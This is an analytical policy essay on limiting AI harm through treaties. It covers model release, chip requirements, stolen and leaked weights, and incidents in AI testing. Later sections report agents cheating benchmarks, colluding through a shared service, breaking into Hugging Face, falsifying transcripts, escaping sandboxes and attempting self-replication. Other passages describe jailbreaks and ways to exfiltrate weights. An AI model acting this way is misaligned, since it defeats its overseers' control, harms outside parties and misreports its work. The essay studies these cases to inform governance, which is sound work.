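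A duty to filter training data would have to cover the same states as a limit on release, because only the developer can filter the data and one strong unfiltered model would be enough for a determined group. It might be easier to negotiate, since filtering is cheap, everyone could still download the model, and a French company could go on publishing weights. But the model would be less useful to legitimate biologists, because the filter also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could make up for this by connecting a filtered model to a database that only trusted users can access. A developer that wanted to publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one would have to pay for two full training runs.

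Outsiders could test whether a published model lacks certain knowledge, but for a private model they would need some other proof. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove it had left certain data out of training without revealing the rest, but these methods take far too much computing for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Research on tracing models may be more useful for the takedown duty, under which repositories would remove prohibited models. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, often disappear when someone fine-tunes or compresses it. Comparing the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other works better and takes little computation. A repository enforcing a takedown would only have to compare each upload with a short list of banned models, whereas mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would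 take millions of comparisons. These checks would still miss models made by merging or distilling a banned one.

### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3, released by Moonshot in July 2026, was the largest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold the weights alone.

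Four bits per weight is a fair assumption for this model. Developers have often published weights at 8 or 16 bits and left others to compress them, with some loss of quality. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI compressed the weights to 4 bits during fine-tuning, so that the model learned to work at that precision, and published them in the MXFP4 format.

The file is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes because MXFP4 adds a shared 8-bit scaling number to each group of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* also lists several parts that Moonshot left uncompressed. Nearly all of these parts work on every token, so together they can't have many more than the 104 billion parameters that are active at a time. If all 104 billion took 16 bits each, the whole file would be about 1.64 terabytes.

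The table converts these sizes into H100s. The last column uses 750 H100s, roughly the number above which the American rule on remote access requires a licence.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size of weights | H100s for one copy | Copies on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 bits per weight | 1.40 TB | 18 | 41 |
| As published, lowest estimate | 1.49 TB | 19 | 39 |
| As published, highest estimate | 1.64 TB | 21 | 35 |
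| Compressed by others to 2.5 bits | 0.88 to 1.05 TB | 11 to 14 | 53 to 68 |
| On the hardware Moonshot recommends | – | 64 | 11 |

The first four rows don't include working memory. A model has to keep a record of each conversation while it answers, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, so a practical installation needs more chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64, but this is for efficiency, because K3 consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, that run faster when a large group of well-connected chips shares them.

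At 2025 prices, 19 H100s would cost about $600,000 and 64 about $2 million. At its published precision, K3 would also not fit on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep, although earlier leading models did.

That protection did not last long. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version that outsiders compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight, should take up between 875 and 1,050 gigabytes, depending on whether the uncompressed parts stayed as they were. That would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. Compression this severe usually makes a model worse, so this version may not be a full substitute for the original. Still, a limit based on chip counts weakens whenever someone finds a better way to compress weights, which they can do without any state's approval.

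Newer hardware also reduces the count. Dell lists its XE9780 server, with Nvidia's B300 chips, as compatible with K3. Eight of those chips together have more than 2 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights as Moonshot published them.

People have run very large models without data-centre chips. In November 2025, Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, on two Apple desktop computers with M3 Ultra processors (InfoQ, 2025). The model produced about 3,500 tokens at 15 tokens a second, which is slow for a business with many customers but usable for one person.

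### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

A given capability also needs less hardware over time because developers keep improving small models. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any size. They estimated that models running on a single card costing less than $2,500 could match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

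According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in December 2024. Less than eight months later, in July 2025, Alibaba released a model with about 30 billion parameters that scored 53. The frontier had moved on by August, when GPT-5 scored 69, but the owner of a gaming computer could now run a model comparable to the best of the previous winter.

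Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. More recently, Ahmad Osman predicted in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that by late 2027 a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models when it appeared in June 2026. Osman's forecast therefore implies a lag of about two years, at least double Epoch AI's estimate, though he called his prediction conservative.

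Neither figure measures dangerous skills. A home computer might match an older frontier model at science questions and still be much worse at writing exploits, as K3 is. But if Osman is right, hardware will protect against a given level of ability for about two years, or for less than one if Epoch AI is right. A cap on private chips could hardly extend that period, since governments would have to restrict ordinary gaming cards.

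### One copy and thousands of agents

Many harmful uses need very little computing. Hannun's two desktops could generate 100,000 words of advice (about 130,000 tokens), more than most novels contain, in less than two and a half hours. A group working on a pathogen could get its answers this way on its own machines, out of sight of cloud companies and inspectors.

A campaign that attacks thousands of companies at once, or a large population of AI agents working for weeks without supervision, needs far more hardware. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. One copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, so the number of agents depends more on how fast the chips process tokens than on how many copies they can hold.

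By a rough calculation, 64 H100s could run about 4,100 K3 agents at once, each writing 15 tokens a second. Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or 2.1 × 10^11 for K3. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If it achieved a tenth of that, it would process about 960 tokens a second, and 64 of them would process about 61,000.

Agents also use computing power to read. If each agent read nine new tokens for every one it wrote, the 64 chips would support only about 410 agents.

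| H100s | Agents that mostly write | Agents that read nine tokens for each one written |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 4,100 | about 410 |
| 750 | about 48,000 | about 4,800 |

The assumed tenth of peak speed is a guess. Real agents also pause while programs run or web pages load, so the same chips might serve more of them. Even if the figures are several times too high, a cluster just below the American threshold could run thousands of agents.

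Governments can therefore use data centres to control large numbers of agents, but not a single copy. They can find the largest clusters, and hosts can check who rents the smaller ones. A host that checked would notice a customer running 64 advanced chips day and night. The American threshold is much too high for this purpose. A rule aimed at a thousand agents running K3 would have to start at between 16 and 160 chips, and would also cover many universities and small companies.

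A group that bought its own 64 chips would escape the hosts' checks, and probably the inspectors too. The main obstacle would be controls on chip sales, which would work better against a group with no hardware than against one that already owned a data centre or could secretly use somebody else's.

Some serious attacks take more computing than a conversation but far less than running thousands of agents. GLM-5.3, for example, produced its working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. A host that noticed only unusually large customers would miss such attacks. To catch them, it would have to screen what customers asked the model to do. It can do this when it runs the model for them, but not when they rent bare chips and install their own copy.

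## Leaked and stolen weights

A limit on release binds developers who would otherwise publish their weights, but weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. A researcher with permission to use a model may pass on its weights, an employee may copy them, or a hacker may break into the data centre that stores them.

The effect on an agreement depends on what the new holder does with the weights. If someone posts them publicly, the result is the same as an open release, except that the developer may not have tested the model for release. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them secret, the result is closer to training outside the agreement, because one more state has the capability but the public does not.

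Theft is in one respect worse for the parties than outside training, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model, and inspectors looking for large clusters would find nothing. The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives a reported cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A state that steals weights may be unable to keep them secret. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, so a model could leak to the public from the agency that stole it.

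### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It sent download links only to researchers it had approved. On 3 March someone posted the models as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model the public could download at the time.

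Shawn Presser, a researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described how the files spread. His torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but among the files that had already arrived he found the personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link downloaded the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told people about it publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumes thousands of people got the models this way.

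Meta said it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers, and began asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright notice against Presser's download script. GitHub applied the notice to the script and all the copies other users had made, 403 repositories in all. The notice did not affect the torrents. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on behalf of the subcommittee on privacy and technology (U.S. Senate, 2023) that LLaMA was still available to anyone in the world. They thought Meta should have expected the leak, and asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model without giving them the weights.

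Presser thought that Meta could easily identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its own list. Identifying the leaker might have deterred the next one, but it could not bring back the files. Copyright also restrained mainly people who were willing to comply with it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Stanford researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, their instruction-following version of LLaMA, while they discussed the matter with Meta.

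### Mistral's leaked model, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024 an account called Miqu Dev uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests it matched or outperformed Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. He commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't ask Hugging Face users to stop sharing it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported that the files were still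 up and that another user had already produced an uncompressed version. About six months after Mensch's comment, Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch* profile page still listed the discussion, which suggests that the upload was still there.

Both leaks seem to have come from people who had the weights with the developer's permission, so better defences against hackers would not have stopped either.

Outsiders also had trouble telling a leak from a deliberate release. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model itself, since the company was known for publishing models without announcement. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. To keep developers from passing off a release as a leak, the parties could hold them responsible for any weights that get out, whatever the cause. But harsh penalties would give a company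 a reason to hide a real theft, so the rule would need to be lenient with companies that report thefts promptly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual reference for how well a developer should guard a model. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

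| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, basic training for staff | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard | 2 |
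| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network, except to serve users | 8 |

SL3 is the first level meant to deal with insiders, so it is the lowest that might have prevented leaks like Meta's and Mistral's, mainly by stopping the companies from handing out copies. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

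Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre would slow the theft of weights. At the speed of Meta's link, Kimi K3's weights (about 1.5 terabytes as published) would leave in just under two hours. If the hardware let out only as much data as the model's answers needed, the limit for 64 H100s running K3 would be around 250 kilobytes a second, since by the earlier rough calculation they write about 61,000 tokens a second. At that rate a thief would need 69 days to get the weights out, and would have to use the whole connection, which customers would notice. But a site with 750 H100s would need a limit nearly 12 times higher, which cuts the time to about six days.

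Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who try to smuggle weights out of a data centre this way. If a thief could compress K3 tenfold and still have a useful model, the 69 days would fall to about a week. RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others thought they would fail or badly obstruct legitimate work.

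### What developers say about their security

Anthropic has published more than most about this. It classifies its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale separate from RAND's. In 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4, partly to protect the weights from being "illicitly obtained" (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

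Anthropic does not appear to think its security has reached the top of the scale. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it says it may one day be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers and is researching "possibly unconventional" ways to stop them. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. That timetable is plausible, since RAND's researchers had warned that some of the strongest measures could take years. It also means Anthropic was already selling access to very capable models while much of the work remained undone.

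Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the predecessor of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say that most such efforts remain voluntary. These documents mostly describe what a company intends to do. Under a treaty, someone would have to check the security itself, but a company has good reasons not to show its defences to inspectors from a rival state.

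### How much the lack of known thefts proves

Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025. None seems to have become public in 2026, nor has any further leak of a leading developer's closed model. In the nearest case, people gained access to a model but took no weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from a tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

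Meta had also reacted quickly in 2023, closing its download link within two hours. Anthropic's response ended the misuse because the contractors had no copy of the model, but Presser had the files and could put them back online the same night.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that states haven't stolen weights. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that steals weights for its own use has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never find out. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, five thefts would all stay secret 59% of the time. Public leaks are visible by nature, so the list of known leaks is probably close to complete.

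That list gives a rough check on the invented rate of 0.1 leaks and thefts a year used earlier. RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Over the nearly four years since the start of 2023, that is about 0.25 to 0.5 a year, not counting any secret thefts. If an agreement had already closed off release and outside training, the mean wait for an escape would be two to four years instead of ten. One or two events are very weak evidence, and they happened when developers shared copies more casually than they would share a dangerous model now. Still, an agreement that stopped every other route would also need to keep weights secure.

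### Which states would have to secure weights

A state can promise that its companies won't publish weights even if it has no influence over who else stores them. Developers keep copies in several places, often under another government's jurisdiction.

| Who holds a copy | Example | States that would need the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic, Meta | Those with leading laboratories |
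| Cloud companies that run closed models for a developer | A data centre abroad that serves local customers | Any of the 30 or so with GPU clouds that store such weights |
| Customers that run their own copy | Mistral's early customer | Wherever those customers operate |
| Outside researchers | The people Meta approved for LLaMA | Wherever they work |
| Defenders who get a model early | Hospitals or power companies in a trial | Wherever they keep it |

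Weights could therefore leak from a country that has never trained a model, which weakens an agreement on release among only a few states. Even if the United States and China both forbade publication, a model might still leak from a bank in a third country. A leak becomes more likely as more places hold the weights, just as ten capable states are harder to rely on than two.

The last row is a problem for the defender-first window that did best in Commey's baseline, because Commey's model leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. If 50 defenders held the weights for the full 1.72 years and each had a 1% chance a year of losing them, the chance of at least one leak before the planned release would be about 58%. Defenders who used the AI model through a monitored service would not add to this risk, but they would depend on the provider.

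The parties can decide how many places hold the weights, which gives them an advantage they lack with outside training. The United States could let its companies store their most capable models only in countries that enforced an agreed level of security, just as it already attaches conditions to chip exports. Countries that wanted to host the models would then have a reason to accept the duty, and the rest would not receive a copy. This would disadvantage customers who want a model on their own premises and governments that don't want to depend on an American data centre. Confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner even while a chip is processing it, might eventually let weights run safely in less trusted places. RAND's experts strongly favoured it but said in 2024 that it was not ready.

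Storing weights in a country also exposes them to its government, and a security standard enforced by that government cannot protect them from it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, and it warns that security is much harder when a government uses its power against organisations in its own country.

An agreement could reasonably set different security levels for different sites. Every holder of a dangerous model could be required to meet SL3, which is meant to stop insiders and criminals, the people most likely to put weights online. Protection against foreign spies needs SL4 or SL5. Few organisations could reach those levels, so requiring them would be practical only if developers kept their strongest models at a few sites.

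The two leading states would also have different motives for each level. The United States and China would both suffer if a model that helped people make pathogens leaked from either country, so each benefits when the other's companies guard against insiders. Neither benefits when the other becomes harder to spy on. Each will probably pay for its own defences against espionage without a treaty, but is unlikely to help its rival with them or let the rival's inspectors see how they work.

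Reporting might be easier to agree on. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for American law would class the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights from a developer's systems as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic 2026). If governments shared reports of these incidents, others could start repairing software or tightening DNA screening before the weights appeared online. But a government would probably not share a report with a rival it suspected of the theft.

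Even good security for weights would leave the methods used to train them exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, whereas knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give it away in a conversation. The strictest protections the study describes include isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. States would need similar measures to keep a restricted training method secret, and those that employ the researchers would have to impose them even if they stored no weights.

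## Whether misuse and loss of control escape by different routes

The number of states an agreement needs may depend on which harm its members most want to prevent. The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have a model, so misuse may escape mainly through released weights, which reach many people with few checks. Loss of control could happen the first time anyone trained or tested a capable enough system. For some months, only the few companies that train the strongest systems would have one, so loss of control may begin there.

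| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Main route, on this view | Released weights | Training and testing inside a developer |
| Duty that would block it | Limit on release | Cap on training, secure testing |
| States needed at first | United States, China and probably France | United States and China |
| States needed if that duty fails | The 30 or so with GPU clouds, then nearly all | Any state where the system could keep running |

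Preventing misuse and preventing loss of control would at first require nearly the same number of states, but those states would have different duties. A limit on releasing model weights would still allow a laboratory to train and test an uncontrollable system in private, while a rule on secure testing would not stop it from publishing a model that had behaved well in the tests but could help a terrorist.

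Releasing model weights matters to misuse partly because people blocked by a closed model can switch to an open one. In a hypothetical example, 100 people try to use a hosted closed model for crime, and the provider stops 90 of them. If no comparable open model exists, ten people get help. If one does exist and half of the 90 can switch to it, 55 get help. Even if the provider stopped all 100, 50 would still get help by switching, whereas a limit on release would reduce the number to ten.

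### Misuse of a closed model

The best-documented case of large-scale misuse involved a hosted model rather than released weights. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how attackers had used Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own.

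A limit on releasing model weights would have done nothing about this campaign, which one state-backed group was enough to carry out. The group accepted that Anthropic could watch its requests, presumably because Claude was better than the open models of the time. One company in one country could carry out the whole response. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that once Anthropic noticed the campaign, it banned the accounts and told the affected organisations, and that it later added classifiers to catch similar abuse.

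But the known cases are a skewed sample. Anthropic found this campaign because every request passed through its own service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies the same reasoning to a later case, in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Someone who runs an open model on their own machines leaves no such record with the developer, so there would be few public cases involving open models whether this kind of misuse was rare or common.

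### What open models can do for attackers

Tests are a better guide here than the list of known cases. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that if someone gave Kimi K3 initial access to a small, weakly defended company network and told it to attack, it could do so without further help. Its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

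Closed models are still much better at this. The two strongest completed the same simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one of ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which stay on in the versions sold to the public. So a criminal can use a weaker model with no effective safeguards, or a stronger one whose provider may refuse the request or close the account. As open models improve, fewer criminals will have a reason to use closed ones.

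For biology, the evidence is mostly demonstrations. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asking a Chinese open model, with its refusals removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and getting an answer. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 within a week and obtained recipes for chemical weapons, including sarin. Neither account describes anyone checking the answers in a laboratory. A wrong or incomplete recipe may still cause alarm, but it would not help a novice much.

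*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks relevant to both medicine and weapons. They registered the design in advance and had the results judged independently. On the main measure, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

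Those percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six, which would almost double it. The usual approximation behind this interval is rough for numbers this small. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but the trial cannot rule out a smaller one that would still matter for a weapon able to kill millions.

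It also shows why benchmark scores are a poor substitute for this kind of trial. By then the leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask and can apply the answer.

The result is also relevant to open models, because Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than OpenAI's o3, one of the leading closed models of mid-2025. So a novice using the best open model of early 2026 would probably have had roughly the same quality of help as the trial's participants, apart from any differences in biological knowledge. Kimi K3 is considerably stronger, and no comparable trial with a model of its generation seems to have appeared.

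*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes, including their existing knowledge, money and time. An attacker who is strong on all six might get in by any route, as the espionage group did, while one who is weak on most of them has to use the easiest one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme needs few people and could pay for false identities.

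The claim about misuse is therefore about half right. It fits the many attackers with few resources, whose easiest route is a released model, but it fits state groups badly, because screening by the hosts of closed models and defences against espionage also matter for them. Biological harm would most justify a limit on release, but nobody has yet shown that released models make novices much more dangerous in biology.

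### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The clearest evidence on loss of control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The agents were allowed to connect to the outside only through a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

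OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how its agents behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

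OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared the service that supplied their software. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the shared service and started leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

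The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they spent days looking for ways round a check that OpenAI had not built. KQED reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold the answers to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

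Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, though only on a small scale. Under any agreement that relies on developers' logs, inspectors would therefore have to check that a system had not altered the record of what it did.

METR's account has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. The investigation also left out earlier incidents during training. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

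This was only a partial loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and harmed another company, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could have stopped them. The activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended, so the fall isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack and intervened.

The case still supports the claim that such failures begin where developers test their strongest systems. At that stage the model is new, the developer has deliberately removed some safeguards, and thousands of copies may be trying to do something dangerous because the test requires it. A limit on releasing weights would not have affected any of this. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers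 warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Tests in other places

MacCarthy describes two further incidents with closed models. In one, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then hide what it had done. In the other, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company. OpenAI reported a similar mistake by Irregular, and Willison (2026) quotes its report at length in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

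| Model | Who tested it or reported the incident | What the model did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI model | Irregular | Attacked a real website whose address matched the fictional target |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Irregular | Changed another company's internal systems |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The UK's AI Security Institute | Tried to insert malicious code into a public software project |
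| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Frontier Security | Downloaded the answers to its test |

Only the first of these happened inside the developer. An agreement on secure testing would therefore have to cover testing companies and government institutes as well as laboratories. It would also have to include the states where they work. That would bring in the United Kingdom, which has no leading developer but tests other countries' models. The number of states would still be small, and a developer could refuse to send its models to a tester that did not meet the standard.

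Smaller firms have had the same trouble. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that an agent built by the security company Horizon3 logged into a device on a co-founder's home network, then got past a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems. At another firm, Armadin, an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. Horizon3's Snehal Antani accuses the frontier laboratories of "fear-mongering" about behaviour that practitioners know well. He may be right that it is familiar, but that makes it less likely to be confined to a few laboratories. Large developers add scale and skill, so 700 of their agents working together could break into a major company, while a single agent scanning a home network is a nuisance.

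The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR wants companies to keep track of such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. Two states could require this of their companies without waiting for others, but rivals would be as reluctant to grant this access as to let each other test unreleased models.

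### The Kimi K3 incident

Kimi K3 appears to be a counterexample, because it is an open model and also reached the outside world. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that K3 had left a test environment. Frontier Security ran the test itself, using software that the British AI Security Institute publishes for building evaluations, so The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) is misleading when it describes the environment as the institute's.

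*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier Security's own report. The test environment blocked most websites but allowed GitHub, because the people who set it up had listed it as a site for downloading software. K3 checked what it could reach, downloaded the benchmark's public files from GitHub and read the solution, without breaking through anything or attacking anyone.

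Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concedes that the sandbox leaked. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, he thinks K3's use of the leak suggests that it lacks the internal restraint of other models. The test is weak evidence for that, because it didn't check whether closed models would also reach GitHub from the same leaky environment. Frontier Security expects other capable models to find such gaps, and OpenAI's agents have done far worse.

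A better argument is that a developer has fewer ways to respond to an escape once it has published the model's weights. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the American models that escaped were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had lowered for testing. Their developers could restore the safeguards, retrain the model or decide not to release it, whereas Moonshot had already published K3's weights.

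### Stopping a system that nobody operates

OpenAI could have ended the July attack by shutting down its own machines. If a released model behaved that way, each person or company running it could stop only their own copies. The hardest system to stop would be one that could obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines, because then even its original user could not switch it off.

Evaluations suggest that models have many, but not all, of the abilities needed to replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan et al., 2024) reported that agents made a working copy of themselves on the researchers' machines in 50% of trials using an open model from Meta and 90% using one from Alibaba. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland et al., 2025) found that the best model tested managed many of the separate steps, but that models struggled to pass identity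 checks and to keep themselves running reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that by the end of 2025 two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of the institute's self-replication tests. The institute still thought that an attempt under real conditions was unlikely to succeed.

Those results predate K3 and the models in the Hugging Face case, so they probably understate what current systems can do. None of the reports on the 2026 incidents describes a model copying its own weights to an outsider's machine.

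Releasing a model's weights would remove one of the obstacles to it copying itself. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre, past the same defences that stop thieves, whereas a released model could download them from a public site. It would still need chips, at least 19 H100s for each copy of K3.

Whether such a system could spread then depends on how quickly hosts find and delete it. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. If hosts delete each copy after five days on average, the copies die out. If hosts in another country take 30 days, the number there doubles about every ten days and grows from one to 100 in about ten weeks. Good enforcement elsewhere doesn't change this, because the copies in the slower country survive and can keep starting new ones abroad.

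The copies could not multiply without limit, however. A country with 1,900 H100s could run at most 100 copies of K3, even if they took over every chip. Keeping advanced chips away from states with careless hosts would therefore partly contain a runaway system, even if those states never joined the agreement. The limit would be much weaker for a smaller model that fitted on a gaming card.

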